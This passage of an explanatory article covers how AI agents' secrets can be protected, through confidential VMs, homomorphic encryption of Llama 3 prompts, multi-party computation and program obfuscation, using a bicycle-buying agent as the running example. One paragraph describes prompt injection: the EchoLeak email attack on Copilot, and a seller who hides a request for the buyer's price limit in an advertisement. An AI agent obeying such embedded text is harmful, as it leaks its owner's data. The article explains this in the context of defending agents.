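A chat request usually goes to one service, which sends back a reply. An AI agent may also keep a long-term memory, use other companies' tools and give tasks to other agents. The bicycle agent, for instance, might consult a price-comparison agent, remember earlier offers and pay through a bank.

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would separate them, but Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, found this slow. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's design allows only about 500 on one server. The researchers simulated 12 hours of work with 10,000 agents and a million prompts. With a machine for each agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, twice the delay with ordinary containers, which are lightweight compartments that share an operating system. The slowest 1% of delays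 exceeded 38 seconds, compared with less than two seconds for containers.

Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to separate them from the software that controls them. A small monitor runs at the highest level. Below it, a management layer controls storage, the graphics processor and all communication. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level and have no direct network access. Before an agent can use a tool or contact another agent, the management layer checks a written policy. The bicycle owner's policy might allow price requests to three named shops and block everything else.

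Omega records the agents' actions in an encrypted log. Each entry includes a number from a protected counter, so the system can detect when an operator restores an old version of the log or of an agent's long-term memory. To save time, Omega measures the unchanging parts of the system once. Later reports add only what is new, such as the agent's code, the user's input and the result.

Bodea and colleagues built Omega on AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. They report that it performs as well as unprotected systems, and that messages between its agents arrive more than ten times faster than messages between separate confidential machines. Omega's policies blocked a range of attacks in a standard test of agents' tool use. Its protection depends on the hardware working correctly, and doesn't cover physical attacks or leaks through timing and other side channels. Because many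 agents share one virtual machine, a flaw in its management layer could expose all of them.

### Gaps between the machines

Omega can check what an agent sends to an outside tool, but it can't control what the tool's operator does with the data. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, concludes that no widely established system yet protects agents from end to end.

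The survey lists attestation across a chain of agents as one of six open problems. The bicycle owner can check her own agent's machine. But if that agent passes the limit to a price-comparison agent, which passes it to a third, she needs evidence about all three machines and the connections between them. A relay attack on any of those connections could expose the limit. The survey also calls for better protection of agents' memories and communication protocols that take attestation into account.

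Large models still run more slowly on protected graphics processors, and a model that writes one token at a time may leak information through the timing of its output. Companies also need to turn technical evidence into records that satisfy rules such as the EU's AI Act.

Agents also have a weakness that attestation was never meant to address. Ordinary programs keep their instructions separate from their data, but a language model can mistake text it reads for an instruction. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 attack called EchoLeak, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A bicycle seller could similarly hide a request for the buyer's maximum price in an advertisement. The agent might then reveal the 900, even while running unaltered software on a genuine and fully patched machine.

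## Llama 3 run on encrypted prompts

Apple's private AI servers work on readable text because, when Apple designed them, homomorphic encryption was too slow for large language models. Several research groups have since run Llama 3 8B on prompts that the host never decrypts. The owner of the bicycle agent would encrypt "Pay up to 900 euros for this bicycle" at home, keep the only key and send the ciphertext. The host would compute on the ciphertext and send back an encrypted answer. Reading the memory through a hypervisor or an interposer on the memory bus would reveal only ciphertext, and the owner wouldn't have to trust the maker of the server's processor.

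### A cipher that can add and multiply

A seller who guessed one coefficient of the travelling agent's polynomial could subtract it to get a multiple of the secret number. Adding a little random noise makes this harder, and the host can still add and multiply.

Suppose the owner's secret number is 1,001. To encrypt a digit *m*, she picks two random numbers, *r* and *q*, and computes

*c* = *m* + 10*r* + 1,001*q*.

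To decrypt, she divides by 1,001, keeps the remainder and reads its last digit. The noise, 10*r*, changes the remainder but not its last digit. She encrypts a 3 and a 2:

- 3 + 10 × 2 + 1,001 × 57 = 57,080
- 2 + 10 × 1 + 1,001 × 34 = 34,046

A host that guesses the 3 can subtract it, but the result, 57,077, isn't a multiple of 1,001. With numbers this small, the host could try every amount of noise, but real ciphers use far larger numbers. The table shows what happens when the host calculates with the two ciphertexts.

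| Calculation | Ciphertext | Remainder | Last digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 91,126 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 × 2 | 1,943,345,680 | 276 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 × 2 × 2 | 66,163,147,021,280 | 309 | 9 | 2 |

The two fresh ciphertexts have remainders of 23 and 12. Adding ciphertexts adds their remainders, and multiplying them multiplies their remainders, so multiplication makes the noise grow much faster. In the last row the remainder should be 276 × 12 = 3,312, which would give the correct digit, 2. But a remainder can't exceed 1,000, so the owner gets 309 and reads a 9. A larger secret number would allow more multiplications before this happens, but a language model needs a great many in a row.

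### Refreshing a ciphertext

The owner could remove the noise by decrypting each ciphertext and encrypting it again, but she would have to do this throughout the computation. In 2009, Craig Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* showed how the host could do it without learning anything. The paper gave the first full construction of an encryption scheme that allows arbitrary computation, 31 years after Rivest and his co-authors raised the idea.

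Decryption is a calculation with the ciphertext and the key as inputs. In bootstrapping, the owner gives the host an encrypted copy of the key, and the host runs the decryption procedure with encrypted arithmetic. The result is the original digit, still encrypted. The noise in this new ciphertext comes only from the decryption steps, however much noise the old one had. If the cipher can handle those steps and at least one more multiplication, the host can refresh its ciphertexts whenever necessary and compute indefinitely.

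The toy cipher fails on its second multiplication, so it can't run its own decryption. Every system that bootstraps also relies on the assumption that it's safe to publish a key encrypted under itself (Kanpak and Unat, 2026, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*).

### Approximate numbers

Language models compute with decimals, and the systems that run them under encryption mostly use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after the initials of its four inventors. CKKS treats noise as a small rounding error.

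Leaving out the encryption, a scale of 100 turns 3.14 into 314 and 2.71 into 271. Their product is 85,094, which has a scale of 10,000, so the host divides by 100 and rounds to get 851, or 8.51. The exact answer is 8.5094. Each such rescaling uses up one "level" of the ciphertext. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the host can do 13 multiplications in a row before it has to restore the levels by bootstrapping. One bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication, and in CKKS it adds a little more error.

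One ciphertext can hold a list of tens of thousands of numbers. The host can add or multiply two lists position by position, or shift the numbers within a list, and has to build every other computation from these operations.

CKKS cannot directly compute softmax, the step that determines how much each token in a language model draws on the earlier ones. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. CKKS has no exponentials or division, so developers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

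A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range. Near zero, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is a fair approximation of *e* to the power *x*. At *x* = −0.5 it gives 0.625 instead of 0.607, but at *x* = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018. Covering a wider range takes a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more multiplications and levels. A few activations in a language model are much larger than the rest, and covering them adds computation to the whole calculation. If a value falls outside the expected range, the result may be badly wrong, and the host can't detect the error.

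### All 32 layers on one processor

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that runs Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts. Themis shrinks the scores before applying softmax, which keeps their range narrow. It then reverses this in steps. Squaring each share and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the softmax of the doubled scores. For scores of 1 and 0, the shares are 0.731 and 0.269. Their squares are 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of 2 and 0. Most of the model's layers need two doublings, and the last layer needs five. Themis replaces the division with another polynomial.

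The researchers gave Themis a prompt of 128 tokens and ran all 32 layers on one H100. The run took 366.4 seconds and up to 58.9 gibibytes of the processor's memory, and it gave the user enough to work out one token of the answer. The timing covers only the server's work on encrypted data. It leaves out the time the user's device takes to split the prompt into tokens, look up their lists of numbers and encrypt them.

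They report that Themis is 4.51 times faster than a baseline, which took 1,651.9 seconds with the same model, prompt and hardware. The baseline is their own adaptation of THOR, a system for BERT, a much smaller and older language model. The baseline spent most of its time on matrix calculations, and nearly two-thirds of that time preparing the model's weights. The host can read the weights, but it has to convert them into the same format as the ciphertexts before it can multiply the two. The baseline converted the same weights repeatedly, while Themis reuses the converted ones. In one layer, this cut the preparation time from 30.3 seconds to 1.1. The speedup therefore shows how badly a design for a small model can fit a large one, but it is weaker evidence of how Themis compares with other systems built for Llama.

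The researchers measured accuracy with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Replacing the exact functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, or about 1%. But they measured this without encryption, on only 1,016 tokens of text, and their paper leaves the encrypted model's perplexity blank. They report that the encrypted model predicted the expected next token in all three runs of a separate test.

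### Other systems and ordinary speed

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) timed Llama 3 8B with and without encryption. Without encryption, the model processed a 128-token prompt in 0.03 seconds on one H100, so Themis is roughly 12,000 times slower.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time on one H100 to 94.5 seconds. Its program automatically works out how to divide the calculation among several processors. It used a different encrypted version of the model, rebuilt from the description in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of that paper used Llama 2 7B and encrypted only the last 128 tokens of a prompt of up to 4,096, an approach that would suit someone asking a private question about a public document.

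The timings for these systems mostly cover processing the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generating the answer, and keeps the model's cache of earlier results encrypted. The team timed its parts separately and added up the results, so their figure for a complete run is an estimate.

| Source | Task | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues, no encryption | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 0.03 s |
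| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 370 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 62 s |
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | 128 encrypted and 2 public tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | 128 encrypted and 2 public tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Park and colleagues, Llama 2 | Up to 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
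| Park and colleagues, Llama 2 | One token of the answer | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | One token of the answer | One A100 | 97 s |

The rows aren't a strict ranking, because the systems also differ in their encryption settings and polynomials. At Cachemir's speed, a 20-token message to a bicycle seller would take about half an hour.

TurboFHE runs less than four times as fast on eight processors as on one, because some steps have to wait for others and the processors have to exchange a lot of data, which encryption makes much larger. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data for 1,024 tokens grows from about 2 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes. Cachemir's cache for a conversation of that length takes up about 17 gigabytes, compared with about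 130 megabytes in the ordinary model. Llama 3 8B's weights normally take up 16 gigabytes, but the converted weights would need 112 terabytes. Cerium's developers used repeating patterns in the converted weights to compress them to 982 gigabytes.

Encryption is much more practical for tasks that need a single answer from a small model. TurboFHE runs BERT on eight H100s in 4.9 seconds, which might be acceptable for sorting confidential documents.

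### Choosing the next word without seeing it

A language model has to choose each token before it can compute the next one. After processing the prompt, it scores every token in its vocabulary, but under encryption the host can't see which score is highest. So in most systems the user's device decrypts the scores, chooses a token, encrypts it and sends it back. The device has to stay online until the answer is finished.

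Kanpak and Unat built AR-HE to keep this loop on the server. The host computes an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the best token and zeros everywhere else. It multiplies this list by the table of numbers that represent each token, which leaves only the chosen token's numbers, still encrypted. The host has to process the entire vocabulary each time, because skipping any tokens would reveal something about which one was chosen.

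The test used GPT-2 Small, which has far fewer weights than Llama 3 8B. On one H100, the first token took 1.29 hours and each later one took 544 seconds. The figure for Llama 3 8B, at least 26 minutes per token, is only a projection. Most of this time is spent running the model rather than choosing tokens, so letting the user choose them would save the server only about 2% of its work on GPT-2. The user would also have to stay online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens.

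The host also can't tell when the model has finished its answer, so the user has to fix the number of tokens in advance. The host then has to compute all of them, even if the answer is shorter.

### What the host still learns

Jayashankar and colleagues note that encryption doesn't hide which model the user asked for, the size of the input or the number of tokens in the answer. The operator can also see when the request arrived and, unless a relay hides it, where it came from. So the operator might learn that someone sent a short prompt at three in the afternoon and asked for 20 tokens.

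The time a calculation takes reveals little beyond this. A host that computes on ciphertexts carries out the same steps whatever the prompt contains, because it can't choose a path based on a value it can't read. Kanpak and Unat ran three prompts through the same set-up, and the times differed by less than 2%, no more than they did between repeated runs of one prompt. On a confidential virtual machine, by contrast, the operator may be able to tell which part of a program is running and infer a decision from it.

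All these systems encrypt the user's prompts but leave the model's weights readable to the host, so a developer who rents machines from a cloud company still has to trust that company with the weights.

### Answers that nobody has checked

Encryption doesn't prove that the host ran the right computation. In the toy cipher, the host can add 4 to the ciphertext 57,080 without knowing the key or the original digit. The result, 57,084, decrypts to 7 instead of 3. A malicious operator could raise the bicycle agent's limit in much the same way. An operator could also save money by running a smaller model, and the owner would still receive a correctly encrypted answer.

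The researchers set this problem aside by assuming an honest-but-curious operator. An owner who can't assume that needs further evidence, such as attestation from a TEE, which requires trusting the hardware again, or a cryptographic proof of the calculation, which adds computation.

The owner also has to be careful about what she tells the host after decrypting. Suppose she gives it the full remainders 23 and 35 from the toy example instead of the digits 3 and 5. The host subtracts them from the ciphertexts 57,080 and 91,126 and gets 57,057 and 91,091. The largest number that divides both is 1,001, her secret key. This mistake is easy to make with CKKS because every decrypted number includes the noise. Li and Micciancio described an attack of this kind in 2021. AR-HE avoids the attack because the user never sends a decrypted result back to the server.

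### An agent that has to answer

Someone who asks a private question can wait for the encrypted answer and decrypt it on their own computer, but the agent buying a bicycle has to deal with a seller. When the seller offers 850 euros, the host can compare this with the encrypted limit of 900, but the result is an encrypted "yes". Somebody with the key has to decrypt it before the seller can act on it.

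If the host has the key, it can decrypt the limit too, so the encryption doesn't hide the limit from the host. If the owner keeps the key, her phone has to decrypt every reply before it goes to the seller. The agent then can't bargain while she is offline, and her phone could compare 850 with 900 by itself in far less time. Encrypted computing helps her only with work that is too heavy for the phone, such as drafting the messages. She could also give the key to a third party or to protected hardware, but then she has to trust that party or the hardware's maker.

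The same thing happens whenever an agent uses the outside world. A search engine needs a readable query and a bank needs a readable payment order. Sander and Tschudin's travelling agents had to take their encrypted scores home for the same reason. (A program that could safely decrypt only its own final results would get around this, which is one aim of obfuscation.)

Keeping the key on the owner's phone has an advantage over sealed hardware that gives readable answers on its own. An operator who rewinds the computation and tries ten different prices gets ten encrypted answers and learns nothing from them. To find the owner's price limit, the operator needs the phone to decrypt the answers, and the phone can count the offers and stop responding.

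### Dividing the secret among several hosts

Multi-party computation lets several computers calculate with a secret that none of them has. Suppose the owner splits her limit of 900 into 6,214 and 4,686 and gives one number, called a share, to each of two hosts. The shares add up to 10,900, which becomes 900 because the hosts keep only the last four digits. Either share alone looks random. Each host can add its shares of two secrets without contacting the other, but the hosts have to exchange messages to multiply the secrets.

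Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, explain the usual method of multiplying shared numbers. Suppose the hosts want to multiply 6 by 7, and each has only a share of both numbers. They also have shares of two random numbers, 2 and 3, and of their product, 6. They disclose the differences, 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4, which reveal nothing about 6 or 7 because the numbers subtracted were random. The answer is 6 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 42, and each host can compute its own share of it.

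The two hosts can reveal the bicycle agent's "yes" and nothing else, so the agent can answer a seller while its owner is offline. But the hosts must not collude, because together they have the whole limit. Trusting them not to might be reasonable if a consumer group ran one of them, but the arrangement would be pointless if the seller secretly controlled both. The second host also has to refuse the first host's repeated requests for comparisons, or the seller can still find the limit in ten offers.

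Sending all the messages takes time. Jayashankar and colleagues cite a system combining the two techniques that takes 91 seconds to run BERT on 128 tokens, even over a fast local network. Cerium does this in 8.8 seconds with homomorphic encryption alone, although it uses eight of Nvidia's newer B200 processors. Zhu and colleagues also combine the two techniques, with the user's computer as one of the parties. They use a type of model whose workload grows more slowly with the length of the text. Their system processed a document of 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100.

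## Programs handed over in obfuscated form

Under homomorphic encryption, somebody with the key has to decrypt the bicycle agent's "yes" or "no" before the seller can act on it. The owner could leave this to a small program on the host that contains the key and decrypts only that answer. But the host would then have the key, somewhere in the program's code.

Handing over an obfuscated program is safe only if the host can run it without learning more than its inputs and outputs. Hohl hoped that scrambled code would resist analysis for half an hour. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs to hide how they work, and cryptographers want one whose protection is lasting and mathematically proven.

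### The virtual black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a 2001 paper by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, defines an ideal obfuscator. The rewritten program must compute the same function as the original. It may be longer and slower, but only within a polynomial bound, which excludes exponential growth. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also compute by sending inputs to the original and reading the outputs.

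Write *O*(*P*) for the obfuscated version of a program *P*. For every efficient attacker *A* who reads *O*(*P*), there must be an efficient simulator *S* that can only query *P*, such that

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ = 1]| ≤ *α*(|*P*|).

Here *S*ᴾ is the simulator's answer after its queries, and *α* shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the program's length. The attacker and the simulator each give a one-bit answer, and having the code must make almost no difference to the answer.

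This ideal would protect secrets that can't be worked out from a program's inputs and outputs, such as the key in the small decryption program. Even so, it would not hide the bicycle agent's limit from a seller who can make ten offers.

### Running a program on its own code

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can take every program and hide everything about it except its input-output behavior. They constructed programs whose code, even when obfuscated, reveals something that nobody can learn by querying them.

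Programs *C* and *D* both contain the same two secret random numbers, say 4172 and 9035, although real ones would be far longer. *C* returns 9035 when its input is 4172, and 0 for any other input. *D* takes another program as input and runs it on 4172. *D* returns 1 if the result is 9035 and 0 otherwise.

Anyone with the code of both programs can run *D* on *C* and get 1. Obfuscation doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled *C* still turns 4172 into 9035 and a scrambled *D* still checks for that.

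Someone who can only query the programs can't tell *C* from a program *Z* that returns 0 for every input. *C* also returns 0 until they happen to try 4172, and with 128-bit numbers the chance of that is 1 in 2¹²⁸ per attempt. They can't give *C* to *D* because they don't have *C*'s code. They could submit a program of their own, but *D* will return 0 unless that program turns the first secret number into the second, and they know neither number. Someone with the code can tell *C* and *Z* apart every time, although under the definition having the code should make almost no difference.

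This argument uses two programs, but the definition concerns one, so Barak and colleagues merged them into a program *F* with one extra input bit. *F* behaves like *C* when the bit is 0 and like *D* when it is 1. Anyone with the code of *F* can make two copies, fix the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and run the second with the first as input, which reveals the secret.

One difficulty remains for circuits, which are programs in the form of a fixed network of logic gates. A circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and each half of *F* is as large as *F* itself, so one half doesn't fit into the other's input. The researchers changed *D* so that it handles one gate at a time. The new *D* contains an encryption key and does three things:

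- It gives out the first secret number with every bit encrypted.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a type of gate, and returns the gate's output, also encrypted.
- It takes a list of encrypted bits and reports whether they spell the second secret number.

A person with the circuit for *C* can run it on the encrypted number gate by gate and use *D* to check the result. The encrypted bits are useless to someone who can only query *C*, because they don't reveal which number to try.

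This last step needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist. An efficient obfuscator could be used to build such functions, so an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator for all circuits is impossible whether or not the assumption is true.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result also holds for most weaker versions of the goal, including those where the obfuscator has unlimited time, the obfuscated program occasionally makes mistakes, or the secret is a single bit. Barak and colleagues also constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure against anyone who can only query them, but whose entire key can be computed from any program that runs them. An owner who wants an agent to carry a signing key therefore can't assume that a general obfuscator will protect the key in every secure signature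 scheme.

The researchers admit that their examples are somewhat contrived, since they rely on a routine that runs other people's programs on a secret number, and few shopping agents contain one. The theorem establishes that some programs cannot be obfuscated, but leaves open whether a particular useful program is one of them.

Obfuscators exist for some narrow classes of programs. One class is conjunctions, which check whether certain bits of their input have certain values and ignore the rest, like a password check that accepts any character in a few positions. Engineers have obfuscated a 64-bit conjunction in 6.7 hours, after which each check took 2.5 seconds.

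The other way forward was to use a weaker definition of obfuscation. Barak and colleagues suggested some that their proof doesn't rule out, and the field has focused on one of these, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), since 2013.

### Two programs that look the same

iO makes a promise about pairs of programs. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

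Suppose the bicycle owner has 1,000 euros and has set aside 100 for delivery. Her agent could contain either of these rules, for prices in whole euros:

- Program A accepts a price if it is at most 1,000 − 100.
- Program B accepts a price if it is at most 900.

She pads the shorter program to the length of the other and obfuscates program A. The host can't tell the result from an obfuscated program B. Program B contains no information about 1,000 or 100, so the host can't learn those numbers from the obfuscated program A either. The same reasoning doesn't apply to 900, because both programs contain it in some form.

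iO therefore hides which of several equivalent programs someone wrote. It doesn't directly promise to hide a secret that every equivalent program might reveal, such as the key in one of the contrived signature schemes.

Cryptographers can do more with this promise by designing programs to suit it. They often use a puncturable function, which produces random-looking values from a secret key and lets the key's owner make a "punctured" key that works for every input except one. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) gives a formal definition. If the owner replaces the full key in a program with the punctured key and the missing value, the program still gives the same outputs, so by iO nobody can detect the change. The punctured key reveals nothing about the missing value, so nobody could detect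 it being replaced with a random number either. An attacker who has the obfuscated program with the full key therefore can't work out anything useful about the value at that input, unless the program outputs it. Arguments like this have made iO a basis for public-key encryption, digital signatures and much else.

### The best possible obfuscation

No other method with output of comparable size can hide more than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suppose another method turns program *P* into *M*(*P*) and hides some secret. Applying iO to *M*(*P*) can't reveal the secret, because anyone who has *M*(*P*) could apply iO themselves. *P* and *M*(*P*) compute the same function, so if the owner first pads *P* to the length of *M*(*P*), the two programs look the same after iO. The obfuscated *P* must therefore hide the secret too. The owner doesn't need to know what the other method is, but the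 argument only applies to secrets that some such method can hide.

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation Are NP-Hard* (Nevin, 2026) describes a simple but inefficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which lists all circuits of the original's size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Equivalent programs of equal size are therefore obfuscated to the same circuit. The search takes too long for all but tiny circuits, so the hard part is getting the same effect quickly.

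The protection also has to depend on the attacker's limited computing power. Nevin cites a theorem by Goldwasser and Rothblum that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can't be secure against attackers with unlimited time, even for simple formulas, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Practical iO would therefore have to rely on some problem being too hard to solve, and much of the field's history has been a search for the right one.

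### From a first candidate to a proof

Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate method for obfuscating general programs in 2013. They used a simplified form of multilinear maps, which encode numbers so that anyone can add and multiply them a limited number of times and then test whether the result is zero. The zero test lets the host read the program's output without a key. They first obfuscated shallow circuits, then used homomorphic encryption to extend the method to all circuits.

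The security rested on a new assumption about these encodings, and the zero test was the weak point. When a result is zero, the test also reveals a small number that depends on the secrets in the encoding. An attacker who collects enough of these numbers can set up and solve equations. In 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry used such numbers to attack several of the schemes that had followed the first one. They could tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs, which iO is supposed to prevent.

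Jain, Lin and Sahai ended this period in 2020 with a construction whose security they could prove from four assumptions that other cryptographers had already studied:

- **Learning with errors:** it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations if every answer is slightly off.
- **Learning parity with noise:** it is also hard if most answers are exact but a few are random.
- **Simple generators:** some functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
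- **Pairings:** certain problems about elliptic curves with an extra operation, called a pairing, are hard.

All four assumptions must hold against attackers with somewhat more computing time than usual. Later constructions need only three, without learning with errors.

A large quantum computer would break the pairings. The host keeps a copy of the obfuscated program, so it can wait for such a computer. A key that has to stay secret for decades would therefore already be at risk.

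### Hints that leaked

Researchers have tried to avoid pairings by building iO from lattice problems such as learning with errors, which have no known efficient quantum attack. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) describes the shared approach. The owner encrypts the program homomorphically. The host computes an encrypted table of the program's outputs and needs a hint to decrypt the table. Like the small decryption program in the bicycle example, the hint has to decrypt the outputs while leaving the program encrypted.

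Each proposal assumed that its hint leaked nothing harmful. *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO* (Hopkins, Jain and Lin, 2021) gave counterexamples to two of these assumptions about a year after they were published. By 2025, according to Hsieh and colleagues, every simple lattice assumption proposed for iO had been attacked or given a counterexample, and they added one of their own. A counterexample is less damaging than an attack. It shows that the assumption fails for some specially built version, so the obfuscator may still be secure, but its security proof now gives little assurance.

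Hsieh and colleagues noticed that the successful attacks concentrated on the hints, or on what the hints revealed about the noise in the ciphertexts. They designed an assumption in which the hints by themselves look random and satisfy exact equations, so they don't obviously reveal anything about the noise. Known attacks don't apply to it directly, but the assumption is new, and its predecessors also looked sound until people had studied them for a while. In 2026 Nevin still listed quantum-secure iO for ordinary programs as an open problem.

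*Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) summarises an obfuscation method by Canetti, Chamon, Mucciolo and Ruckenstein that does not use lattices. It applies to reversible circuits, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The method hides each gate among random-looking circuits that together do nothing, then scrambles the joins between neighbouring pieces. It requires an obfuscator for random circuits, which they propose to build from many small changes that preserve the circuit's function. The security argument depends on an unproved assumption about how random the pieces look.

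Security may be even harder to prove for obfuscators of quantum programs. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) considers proofs based on falsifiable assumptions, which an efficient game can test. A standard proof of this kind would turn any attack on the obfuscator into an attack on the assumption. The paper describes an attacker with unlimited computing power and an efficient imitation that the proof can't distinguish from it. If the proof worked with the attacker, it would also work with the imitation, and the proof and imitation together would be an efficient attack on the assumption. So either no such proof exists or the assumption is false.

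### What it costs now

When the 2020 result appeared, Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called it amazing theory but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to make indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) practical, but the paper's June 2026 revision still describes iO as far from practical.

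Many iO schemes start from functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn the result of one function on an encrypted input and nothing else. To turn this into iO, these schemes usually make the host run the whole encryption procedure inside the decryption procedure, once for every bit of the input. Diamond iO replaces this recursion with matrix multiplication. The obfuscated program contains two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. To try a price of 850, which is 1101010010 in binary, the host multiplies the ten matrices that match those bits. Twenty matrices are enough for all 1,024 possible prices. Each price leads to a different secret key, so the host can't cancel out the secrets by subtracting the results for two prices.

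Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, or more than 10³⁵ times. The factor is so large mainly because the old method was so slow. The conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time, and nearly all the rest is spent on decryption, which is still slow.

The software covers only part of the design. Suegami (2025) described its limits in a June 2025 talk, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*. The program implemented the matrix technique, but it handled only linear operations on the encrypted data and hid a key rather than a whole circuit. It also lacked the step that turns a restricted form of obfuscation into full iO. One component could not be proven secure, and the chosen parameters might have been too optimistic.

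Diamond iO's theoretical security is also uncertain because it relies on a new lattice assumption and on one from a family that Hsieh and colleagues had attacked. Suegami proposed two changes that would avoid the known attacks.

*Machina iO*, a roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation research group PSE, puts the project at 10% complete. It schedules the first obfuscation of a program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026, and calls this the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". A lookup table can replace obfuscation when a program has few possible inputs. The bicycle owner could publish a list of 1,024 prices with "yes" or "no" beside each. The list would be a perfect black box because it contains only inputs and outputs, and it would need no cryptography. With 64 input bits, the list would have about 18 billion billion entries, too many to publish.

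Engineers are publishing designs that need indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) without including it. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham et al., 2026) presents circuits for a signing key that a quantum computer destroys by using it once. Parts of the design are insecure without obfuscation. Muraleedharan and colleagues knew of a method whose output grows only slightly faster than the original program, but they found even that overhead too large and published the unobfuscated version.

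### When only part of the code is secret

Most of a program usually isn't secret. The bicycle agent might contain ten megabytes of public code and catalogues and one kilobyte of private bargaining rules. Ordinary iO would obfuscate all of it, and almost all the overhead would come from the public ten megabytes.

*On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Abhishek Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies how to obfuscate only a program's secret part. (The 2020 construction is by a different Jain, Aayush.) The paper writes a program as *M*[*pub*], where *M* is secret and *pub* is public. In fully succinct iO, the obfuscated program's size depends on *M* but doesn't grow with *pub* or the length of the input. If two secret parts of equal size give the same results with the same public part, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart, even if they can read *pub*.

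Each time the host runs the obfuscated kilobyte, it supplies the ten-megabyte public part as an extra input, along with the seller's price. A dishonest host could supply something else, such as a public part that prints the secret rules. The obfuscated program therefore contains a short hash of the genuine public part and rejects anything that doesn't match.

The hash complicates the proof because many files share any given hash, although nobody can find two that do. Two sets of bargaining rules that agree for the genuine file might differ for one of those others, and then iO's guarantee doesn't apply to them. Jain and colleagues use a special hash whose key can guarantee that only the genuine value is possible at one chosen position in the file. Nobody can tell from the key which position that is. The proof moves the guarantee from position to position to cover the whole file.

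This arrangement hides more than splitting the agent between ordinary code and protected hardware does, because in a split the host sees every message that crosses the boundary. Suppose one set of rules consults the catalogue's winter prices and another consults the summer prices, but both always make the same offers. Under fully succinct iO, the host still sees the inputs and the offers but can't tell which set of rules the agent has.

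What Jain and colleagues have proved is a weaker version. It covers pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a formal system called PV, which deals with efficient computations. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some equivalent programs have no such proof. To cover those, the researchers need one of two further tools, both equally compact:

- witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can open it, or
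- very short proofs that are unique for each statement.

They show that fully succinct iO would provide these tools, so the tools are necessary for it. Neither is known to follow from standard assumptions in the compact form required. There is a lattice-based candidate for the first. Researchers have attacked the assumption behind it, but Jain and colleagues know of no attack on the scheme itself.

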